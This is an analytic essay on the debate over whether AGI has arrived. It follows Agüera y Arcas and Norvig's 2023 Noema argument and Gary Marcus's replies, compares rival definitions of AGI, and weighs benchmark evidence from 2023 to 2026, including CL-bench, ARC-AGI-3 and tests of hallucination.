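# Is AGI Already Here? Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's Claim and Gary Marcus's Reply

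## What Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means machine intelligence that can do many kinds of task instead of one. Researchers have never agreed on how well it has to do them. The disagreement mattered little while every AI system did a single job, but it began to matter with ChatGPT. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in the magazine Noema in October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that people will one day recognise the chatbots of that year, despite their faults, as the first true examples of AGI.

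Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president and fellow at Google, where he founded the Paradigms of Intelligence research team. Peter Norvig, formerly Google's director of research and now at Stanford, wrote the world's most widely used AI textbook with Stuart Russell. About a week later, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), calling the essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting". Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a long-standing critic of current AI, and Davis is a professor of computer science at New York University.

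The systems in dispute are language models, neural networks that assign a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Engineers train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous amount of writing. A chatbot then answers by choosing a word, adding it to the text and predicting again. This procedure does not specifically target translating or summarising, and few people expected it to produce much. Agüera y Arcas's team was working on next-word prediction for Google's phone keyboard in 2015, and he told Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, in 2026 that he knew nobody at the time who thought it would lead to general intelligence. He changed his mind in 2021, during late-night chats with an early Google model called LaMDA, when he found that he could define a new term, ask the model to apply it, and get a sensible result.

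Researchers use the term in-context learning for this ability to take on a new task from the prompt, without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, distinguished three versions of it. In few-shot learning, the prompt holds as many worked examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100. One-shot learning allows a single example, and zero-shot learning allows only an instruction in plain language. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with several, so it had most of the ability before seeing any examples. The Noema essay gives an example of a zero-shot prompt, which defines "equiantonyms" as pairs of opposites with the same number of letters and requests some ("give" and "take" would be a correct answer).

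### From narrow systems to general ones

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig begin with earlier AI systems, which they consider narrow. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, and IBM's Deep Blue only played chess. These programs followed hand-written rules. Later neural networks, such as the Go-playing AlphaGo, learned from data instead, but engineers still chose their tasks in advance. They argue that a network trained on several tasks at once is still narrow, because engineers had to envision each task and spent much of their effort labelling data for it.

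The essay uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and names ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude. These models differ in five ways. They cover any topic that people have written about online. They do many tasks, from telling stories to customer support. They handle several modalities, including text and images and, in some systems, audio, video or data from a robot's sensors. They converse in dozens of languages and can translate between pairs that had no example translations in the training data. They are also instructable, through in-context learning. A model that can learn from a prompt isn't limited to the tasks it was trained on, so it can do things its designers never thought of.

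The argument depends mostly on instructability. A sceptic can attribute the other four to a very large and varied training set, and can also dispute what counts as a separate domain. One blogger did the latter in *What would superhuman intelligence even mean?* (December 2023). The chess engine Stockfish uses many strategies and manoeuvres, some of them new to human players, but it only plays chess. Essay writing, Italian and Python may likewise belong to a single domain, which the blogger calls "word-smashing". This is a good objection to a list of topics and tasks, but it works less well against instructability, since nobody can get Stockfish to play draughts by explaining the rules to it.

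The essay concludes that generality "has already been achieved" and that what remains is improvement. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledge that the models invent citations and court cases, show biases, and make mistakes in simple arithmetic. They write that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence, "which is a whole other project". But the models of 2023 could improve a lot without becoming flawless. A careful law clerk, for example, avoids inventing court cases without being superintelligent.

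The essay also looks, at first, as if it contradicts itself. It asks for a "multidimensional scorecard" in place of a yes-or-no verdict and describes general intelligence as continuous, yet it finds a "meaningful discontinuity" between narrow and general systems. The two fit together if the break is in the range of tasks and the continuum is in the quality of the work. Whether a system will attempt a task that nobody planned for is close to a yes-or-no matter. How well it then does is not. (The authors do make a strong claim about quality too, that the models are competent at nearly any information task, but the argument from generality can stand without it.)

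### The comparison with ENIAC

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig use ENIAC, the computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, to argue that a system can be general despite its flaws. ENIAC could follow instructions in sequence, repeat them in loops, and choose between them based on an earlier result, which predecessors such as the Differential Analyzer could not do. Today's computers far exceed it in speed, memory and reliability, but it is still recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

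Lawyers and historians have long asked whether ENIAC was truly general-purpose, as Haigh, Priestley and Rope note in their 2014 article *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”*. At first its operators set up each problem by running wires between several dozen units and turning a mass of switches. One member of the team later likened this to building a special-purpose computer out of ENIAC parts for every new application. The number of parts also limited what a program could contain. The multiplier had 24 controls, each good for one multiplication instruction, and ten counters in another unit limited the number of loops and conditional tests. ENIAC did not run programs written as lists of coded instructions until April 1948, after John von Neumann, Adele Goldstine and others had worked out a new control system. Even then it kept breaking down until the physicist Nick Metropolis slowed its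 clock from 100 to 60 kilohertz.

The first general-purpose computer became general gradually and was unreliable for years, but it still seems fair to call it the first. This history helps the essay's argument more than it hurts it.

But ENIAC was general in what people could program it to do. A program specifies every step a working machine will take, while a prompt specifies much less. When ENIAC made an error, its operators could often trace it to a burnt-out tube and replace the tube, but when a language model gets a multiplication wrong, no part has failed.

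In-context learning can be general in the literal sense that ENIAC was, and there are proofs. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, showed that a single fixed transformer (the network design behind today's language models) can compute any computable function if given the right prompt. Each function has a prompt that works for every input. The proof writes the function as a program for a simple two-tape machine with seven kinds of instruction and puts that program in the prompt. The network then writes out each step, which lets it recover the state of the tapes from its own output. Qiu and colleagues constructed this network by hand and assumed exact arithmetic. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) has a similar result for a model that Google had released, gemini-1.5-pro-001. With one fixed system prompt and a window onto just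 two symbols at a time, the model can simulate a universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program.

These results are weaker than they sound, since a cheap laptop is universal in the same sense. In both proofs, someone has already worked out the procedure and the model only has to execute it. Agüera y Arcas was struck instead by LaMDA's ability to find its own way of carrying out a task he had only described. In-context learning requires far less of the user than ENIAC did, but it also guarantees far less about the result.

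How far in-context learning can generalise is an empirical question. The essay describes extending a model's tasks to "anything that can be described", which seems too generous. *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2025) reports that abundant training data does not by itself let a model handle entirely new problems, though more diverse training tasks help. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) adds that training on many similar tasks can push a model towards a specialised solution that works well only on new tasks of the same sort.

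Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test on large models, *CL-bench*. They had experts write material that was very unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as the legal system of an invented country or a new programming language, and set 1,899 tasks that depended on it. Ten frontier models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. When the researchers withheld the material, the models solved less than 1% of the tasks, so they were learning something from the prompt.

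The scores are low in large part because the marking is strict. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its criteria, and tasks have 16.6 criteria on average. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others, would solve about 0.9^16.6, or 17%, of the tasks. This is only a rough guide, since the criteria are surely not independent, but it suggests that a model can learn most of a new body of rules and still fail most of the tasks.

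### Graphics chips and the web

Marcus and Davis grant that it is "certainly interesting" that a system trained to predict text can do so many other things. They deny that this makes it a general intelligence, because technologies often prove useful far beyond their first purpose without being AGI. Engineers developed graphics chips (GPUs) for video games, and people now use them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. The web began as a way to share scientific papers and became a place to shop.

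The comparison with graphics chips doesn't answer the argument about in-context learning. Programmers had to write new software for each new use of the chips, and the ingenuity was theirs, but someone can explain equiantonyms to a chatbot without writing any software.

The objection is strong against the ENIAC comparison, though. A graphics chip is programmable and has much the same kind of generality as ENIAC, but nobody mistakes it for a mind. Generality was enough for a computer because the programmer supplies the competence, while an intelligence has to supply its own. So ENIAC could be slow and still be a general-purpose computer, but how well a model does its tasks bears on whether it is an AGI at all. The essay treats performance as something for later versions to improve.

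Marcus and Davis also argue that if language models were AGI, presumably everybody would use them for everything, whereas people working in robotics, planning or game playing mostly used other methods. This argument is weaker, because humans are generally intelligent and still use calculators.

### Why others were reluctant

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig devote much of the essay to why most commentators will not say that AGI has arrived, and they give four reasons.

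Agüera y Arcas and Norvig respect one of the reasons for doubting that AGI is here, a healthy scepticism about metrics. A person who passes a law exam probably has many related skills, but a model's training may be tuned to the exam. Fluent prose also misleads people. They call this the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", after the hero of *Being There*, whom people take seriously because he looks like someone they should.

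Another reason is "ideological commitment" to rival theories, and they name Marcus and the linguist Noam Chomsky here. For decades many researchers held that thinking consists of manipulating symbols by the rules of logic. Marcus allows neural networks a part in AGI but believes that it also needs symbol manipulation, and they quote him as saying that frontier models "have no actual idea what they are saying or doing". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that neural networks can learn symbolic representations and can approximate any function that a computer can compute. This answer is about what is possible in principle. In 2026 Agüera y Arcas agreed with his interviewer at Poggio Lab that universality of this sort does not settle what a system can learn in practice.

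Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are more convincing when they distinguish two kinds of criticism. A prescriptive critic says that a system must pass the test and also work in a certain way. The essay rejects this, arguing that if the test is not enough, it should be amended. An empirical critic says that a method will not work, and a system that passes the test can prove that critic wrong.

The remaining two reasons are human exceptionalism, which is the wish to keep something special for our species (or for living things), and worry about AGI's effect on jobs and wealth. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also discuss consciousness under exceptionalism. They would leave it out of the definition because no one knows how to measure it and because it would not change how well a system does any task.

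Marcus and Davis understandably found this "condescending". Apart from the point about metrics, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attribute disagreement to the critics' ideology, pride or economic fear, and they advise critics to "hold off for a few weeks" before they next call AI hype. The diagnosis also doesn't fit the reply very well, because Marcus and Davis mostly list things that the models of 2023 could not do dependably, such as five-digit multiplication, following the rules of chess, or writing a biography without making things up. By the essay's own distinction, this is useful, empirical criticism.

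In the 2026 interview, Agüera y Arcas still suspected that experts resist the claim because they are invested in their own exceptionalism. He also complained, more fairly, that critics take one silly answer as proof that a model lacks an ability, though nobody concludes this about people who fail brain teasers. A sensible comparison would use error rates over many problems. He conceded that the models are "jagged", very good at some things and very bad at others, and that long-term memory remains unsolved.

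### Norvig's restatement

Norvig put the claim more modestly in Digital Disruption's November podcast *AGI Is Here* (2025). He said the machines are "certainly flawed in many, many, many ways", but "if you take the G seriously" (the transcript has "GE"), programmers moved in "2022 or so" from writing programs that do one specific thing to writing general programs that do things their inventors never foresaw. He again cited ENIAC, which was a terrible computer by today's standards but, with its branching and memory, was as general as a Turing machine. He does not much like the term AGI, which he thinks has no clear definition, and he expects no single moment of arrival. He suspects that if someone had produced a present-day chatbot in 1990, everyone would have said AGI was here, and that people resist the idea now because the change was gradual. That may be right, though people in 1990 might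 have changed their minds after using the chatbot for a month. He would rather work on making the systems more reliable and safer.

Marcus has less to deny when the claim takes this form. He accepts that the models do many things nobody trained them for, but he objects to calling that AGI because his own definition also requires reliability. To judge such a claim, whether about the models of 2023 or later ones, a reader has to decide what AGI means, whether the system meets that definition, and what follows if it does. People tend to skip the last question, as if the label settled it. The blogger with the chess engine thought that choosing between the two views of language models would reveal little or nothing about their economic and social effects.

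## Choosing a definition of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. From 2001, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the term with a less demanding meaning, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review these and seven other definitions in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, and note that Legg and Goertzel's definition doesn't specify which tasks or which people. It also doesn't specify how often a system must get a task right to count as able to do it, which is the issue Marcus cares most about.

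### Breadth, reliability and the typical human

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig chose a definition of AGI based on breadth with some competence. They wrote that frontier models were generally intelligent "according to the everyday meanings of those two words", and they never define the term more exactly. Their five kinds of breadth show a reader where to look, but they set no pass mark, as one would expect given that they think of general intelligence as a scorecard and not a yes-or-no matter. The closest they come is to distinguish systems that do preset tasks from systems that take on new ones. They never say how much competence must come with the breadth, so a system that attempted everything and did most of it badly might pass.

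Marcus had published his own definition well before. In May 2022, after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. His definition for the bet was that an AGI must be "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". Legg said he was happy with this, and by Marcus's account Goertzel accepted it too. Marcus's later post *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* dates the definition to May 2023, but the letter includes an update from 7 June 2022. ChatGPT didn't exist then, so Marcus can't have written the definition to exclude it.

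The argument for this standard is that people want to hand over a task without checking every result. Nobody can tell from its wording when a system has met it, so Marcus added five tests. They include following the plot of a film, cooking in a stranger's kitchen, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would win the bet if a single system passed three of the five.

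In 2023 Legg wrote on X that AGI, by which he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can ordinarily do, was not far off. Marcus thought this lowered the standard, like dropping a basketball rim from 10 feet to 7. He pointed out that people are bad at long multiplication, yet nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better at it than the average person. But Legg's definition includes a comparison group, which Marcus's doesn't, and "virtually all" is strict enough that a system with a few serious weaknesses would fail however well it did on other tasks.

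### Levels of AGI

Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI*, the DeepMind paper with the nine definitions. Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with two scales, performance and generality. On the generality scale, a system is either narrow or general, and a general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
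|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the median of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
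| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so one outstanding skill doesn't raise its rating. Above Level 1, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. On this scale, the chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple code but only emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, and they were rated "Emerging AGI" overall.

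In discussing the Noema essay, Morris and colleagues agree that generality is crucial, but they also want to measure performance, because a model that writes code but isn't reliably correct is not yet good enough. They put the essay's definition at the Emerging level. Legg's older definition and most of the others fit Competent. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", fits Exceptional. People who said "AGI" in 2023 could therefore mean systems three levels apart.

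The scheme has a large gap, which Morris and colleagues admit. They don't list the tasks, and they hesitate to say what share of them a system must pass, though they think it should be very high and probably not all. So two people can accept the levels and still disagree about where a given model belongs.

### One model, four standards

Little of the dispute over GPT-4, the model behind the best version of ChatGPT in 2023, was about facts. Both sides agreed that it took on tasks nobody had trained it for, but also that it invented citations and got arithmetic wrong.

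GPT-4 was an AGI by the breadth standard. Marcus and Davis accept most of the underlying facts but reject the label. They contest one factual claim, that the models perform "competently at pretty much any information task" that people can do in language. They call this "just obviously not so" and give counterexamples such as reading a full-length book and cross-examining a hostile witness. Marcus and Davis were surely right about the models of 2023. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that the models were not fully qualified to be lawyers or doctors, and much of that work consists of information tasks.

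GPT-4 failed Marcus's standard, and the two sides almost agreed on this, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede the faults that make it fail. It also failed Legg's standard by his own reckoning, because he called AGI "not too far off," which means it had not arrived. Legg and Marcus disagreed in their forecasts of how far off it was. On DeepMind's scale GPT-4 was an Emerging AGI, a label that lets Agüera y Arcas and Norvig call it AGI while Marcus can stress that it is only emerging.

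### The 2025 definition

Marcus later co-wrote, with 32 others, a definition that does come with a list of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. Testers give the model adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give people. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

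| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

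A third of the 30-point gain came from higher scores on seeing and hearing. Neither model could store new memories for the long term, and retrieval, which includes not making things up, did not improve. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had published scores on the project's page for only these two models and no newer ones.

The total is easy to misread because it is, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out, an arithmetic mean of the separate scores. A model with full marks in nine abilities and no long-term memory storage would get 90%, which sounds close to AGI, but it would have to relearn its job every day. The scale is also a slightly odd one for Marcus to endorse, because although reliability presumably matters in every test, avoiding hallucination is a separate item in only one of the ten abilities.

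### Who moved the goalposts?

The charge that the Noema essay lowered the standard for AGI is mostly right. When Marcus and Davis asked Legg whether he accepted the essay's argument, he answered politely, and they took his answer as agreement that the standard had dropped. Of the nine definitions, the closest precedent is probably Murray Shanahan's from 2015, an AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human", but it still demands more than the essay's standard of taking on new tasks with some success.

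Marcus's criticism of other people's definitions is weaker. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* he lists OpenAI's economic definition among the "mission creep" that followed his own, but it comes from OpenAI's charter, which is four years older than the letter to Musk in which he gave his. Legg didn't change his definition much either. His 2023 standard is close to what he and Goertzel were saying in 2001, and he could accept Marcus's wording in between because "human intelligence" doesn't specify which human. Marcus's complaint about a reported plan by Microsoft and OpenAI to define AGI as $100 billion in profits is much stronger, because the iPhone met that standard long ago and isn't AGI.

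Legg made the opposite complaint, that some people now set a standard for AGI that most humans would fail. Marcus answered that he hadn't changed his standard, and he does still define AGI with the same sentence. Two of his five tests in 2022 already required expertise that ordinary people lack. But he now seems to interpret his definition more strictly. When he writes "I expect a calculator to be right every time" and names the Star Trek computer as the goal, he is asking for much more than reliability comparable to a human's.

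Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a 2026 blog post from the consultancy, accuses Marcus of pushing the definition of AGI towards superintelligence, citing the ten requirements in his bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage. One of them is an Oscar-calibre screenplay, according to Roytburg (2026) in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, and hardly any well-educated adult could write one.

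In another respect the bar for AGI has been lowered, and Marcus went along with it. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "grease a car" and "have a fight". A later test attributed to Steve Wozniak involved making coffee in a stranger's home, and Marcus's kitchen test of 2022 extends it. Both *Levels of AGI* and the 2025 definition deliberately leave out physical skills. That may well be right, since a paralysed person is no less intelligent, but it removes a requirement that is hard for machines to meet.

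### Does it matter how the system works?

All of these definitions can be applied by watching what a system does, and some critics think this is the mistake. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would call that criticism prescriptive rather than empirical, and would tell the critics to amend the test if it isn't good enough. Morris and colleagues follow much the same rule, "capabilities, not processes", but add that better tools for looking inside networks might make measuring processes useful one day.

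In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, argued in Nature that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence. The first is roughly the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. The second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problems in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the models had reached the first two, and that few humans reach the third. They argued that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, because we don't demand these of any individual person. They also argued that it doesn't require a humanlike design, because the human brain is only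 one way to build a mind. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that we infer other people's understanding from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should judge machines the same way.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in the same journal. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, says that Chen and his co-authors redefine AGI as success on benchmarks, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. It cites a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and could then sort pictures they had never seen, though nobody concludes from this that pigeons reason abstractly. It also cites a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The final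 ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models answered confidently even when the prompt flagged the uncertainty.

The best reply for Chen's side is that the news example shows different behaviour, not the same behaviour coming from different processes, and that the difference went unnoticed because the test recorded only the final rating. A better test would also score confidence, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig recommend. The same reply applies to the pigeons, since giving them other tasks would show how far their skill transfers.

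The best reply for Marcus's side treats how a system produces its answers as evidence of general intelligence rather than a requirement for it. No test covers everything, so anyone who calls a system generally intelligent is also predicting how it will do on tasks that nobody has tried. That prediction is fairly safe for a human but less so for a model, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig grant in their remarks on law exams. In the comments at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin similarly argues that knowing a human brain produced an answer is relevant information, and that using it is good reasoning rather than bias. Because this argument is empirical, the essay's distinction doesn't refute it, but the argument gets weaker as models succeed on more tasks that are really new.

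Maudlin argues that behaviour can't be what intelligence is, because a look-up table with a stored answer for every possible conversation would behave perfectly and have no intelligence. This seems right about the concept of intelligence, but it is less helpful for judging actual models. Such a table might have to be larger than the visible universe, and a real system has to be far smaller. Maudlin replies that language models prove an unintelligent system can be small, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which the argument was supposed to establish.

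Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and his co-authors first define AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, and later dismiss the demand for a body as an "anthropocentric bias". Their definition is already anthropocentric because it uses humans as the measure. They also set aside the view that even humans lack general intelligence. Later that month, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, asked in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* whether humans are truly general, and argued that AGI is a flawed concept even in its most coherent form. Another option is to drop the term, though few people seem likely to do so.

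### Brockman and Huang

When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When reporters asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer had any contractual effect (OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once depended on it) and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, interpreted these remarks to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. According to Gizmodo, Brockman mainly argued that people will look back in a few years and date the creation of AGI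 to about this time. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had made the same prediction about the models of 2023.

Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra and the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI had used to train it. Roytburg counts this as his third such announcement. In March, Huang had been answering a test from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether an AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion. Huang said yes, and added that the company needn't stay that valuable, since "you didn't say forever". Fortune (2026) notes that few researchers accept this test because it is narrower than most definitions. Huang didn't mention the test in September. TechSpot reports that he had also called the milestone senseless on an earnings call.

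Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang clearly does, but he would whether or not his claim was true. The missing definition is the bigger problem. If breadth is enough, AGI arrived by 2023, so Astra can't mark its arrival. If AGI requires more than breadth, someone has to specify how much more before anyone can check whether Astra has it.

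Forrester applied criteria it had published in August 2025 and concluded that Astra met them and was "barely competent" AGI. The first stage in those criteria requires some demanding abilities, such as carrying out related tasks over days and spotting gaps in one's own knowledge. But the system need only work within a specific domain and under close supervision, so "general" is a strange word for it. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the "well-educated adult" standard, "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI, even though the models are astounding".

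## Testing the claim on tasks, from 2023 to 2026

The most testable claim in the Noema essay is that frontier models were competent at nearly any information task. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited it to tasks that people can pose and answer in ordinary language and on which performance can be measured. These conditions exclude some of the counterexamples in Marcus and Davis's reply, such as cross-examining a hostile witness, which has no agreed score. Five-digit multiplication still qualifies, and Marcus and Davis remarked that a nine-year-old could do it better than a language model.

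### Multiplication

Dziri, Lu and colleagues had already measured this in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but two four-digit numbers only 4% of the time.

Part of this collapse comes from the scoring. The product of two five-digit numbers has up to ten digits, and a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. If a model gets each digit right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get a ten-digit product right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). At 99.9% per digit, the figure is about 99%. So a model's accuracy per digit can improve steadily while its score on whole products stays close to zero and then rises sharply.

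Researchers had reported that some abilities appeared suddenly once language models reached a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which the Noema essay cites, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, and most of the suddenness disappeared.

The scoring method doesn't fully explain GPT-4's low scores, though. On the same assumption of independence, 59% on three-digit numbers implies about 92% accuracy per digit. If that had held for four-digit numbers, GPT-4 would have got about half of those products right, but it got 4%. The individual digits were also harder to get right in the longer products. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, but a middle digit depends on many partial products and carries. All-or-nothing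 scoring is also appropriate for most purposes, since one wrong digit in ten is enough to make an invoice wrong.

Newer models do much better at arithmetic. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes a test in which Astra had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It got 100% on 500 arithmetic problems, as had GPT-5.5. Those problems may be easier than five-digit products, so this doesn't quite show that Astra can multiply five-digit numbers without written reasoning. There is little doubt that it can do so with tools. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners when it could run code, and a program that multiplies two numbers takes one line. However, a model with a code interpreter differs slightly from the bare language models that the essay was about.

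### Kinship, chess and biographies

Marcus and Davis also wrote that the models couldn't reliably generalise kinship relations. Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested one form of this in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) and found that GPT-4 often couldn't reverse a fact it had learned in one direction. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

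This was a failure of recall more than of logic, because a model can usually reverse a fact that is in its prompt. A model that can search the web can therefore get around the problem. It is harder to tell whether models without search have overcome it, because the paper made Mary Lee Pfeiffer famous among AI researchers, and newer models may have been trained on text about her.

In chess, the complaint was that models broke the rules even though the text they learn from explains them well. Astra solved 78% of 900 chess puzzles without written reasoning, against 34% for GPT-5.5. Solving a puzzle requires a legal move, so Astra must apply the rules correctly most of the time. This is weaker evidence about whole games, because a player whose moves each have an independent 99% chance of being legal has only a 67% chance of making 40 moves without an illegal one.

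Biographies are the counterexample that has held up best. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split the biographies that ChatGPT wrote into single statements and checked each against Wikipedia, which supported only 58% of them. A more recent test of the same weakness is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. In November 2026 the firm reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on only 4% in October. Language models evidently don't have to make things up this often, but one of the two strongest public models still does. (A low guessing rate isn't the same as knowing a lot, of course. A model that declined every question would never guess.)

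### Problems that are not in the training data

The Mary Lee Pfeiffer example illustrates a larger worry in the reply. GPT-4 had impressive scores on law exams, but OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, so outsiders couldn't know how many such exams it had learned from. If a model has seen the questions, or close copies of them, its score partly measures memory, a problem researchers call contamination. A high score may still be deserved, but nobody outside the company can tell.

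One remedy is to test models on new problems and keep those problems private. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. At each step, a model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The model has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time, and 100% means matching them on every level.

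On the semi-private set of games, the best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) and 99.9% with a different harness. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the second harness, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the "provider adapter", also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, discounts the higher score because of the gap between the two. That seems too harsh. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, while with the standard harness its scores ranged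 from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the standard harness, it mostly lacked access to its own earlier thinking, which human players have automatically. The adapter also uses general features of OpenAI's system and contains nothing specific to these games.

Constantin's objection applies better to Zeng and colleagues' harness, which makes a model write each game's mechanism as a program, test the program, and plan with it. Older models reached 99% on the public games with this harness. More of the credit for that score belongs to the people who designed the procedure.

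Astra, run in the adapter at maximum effort, also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the result was impressive but not proof of AGI. He expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

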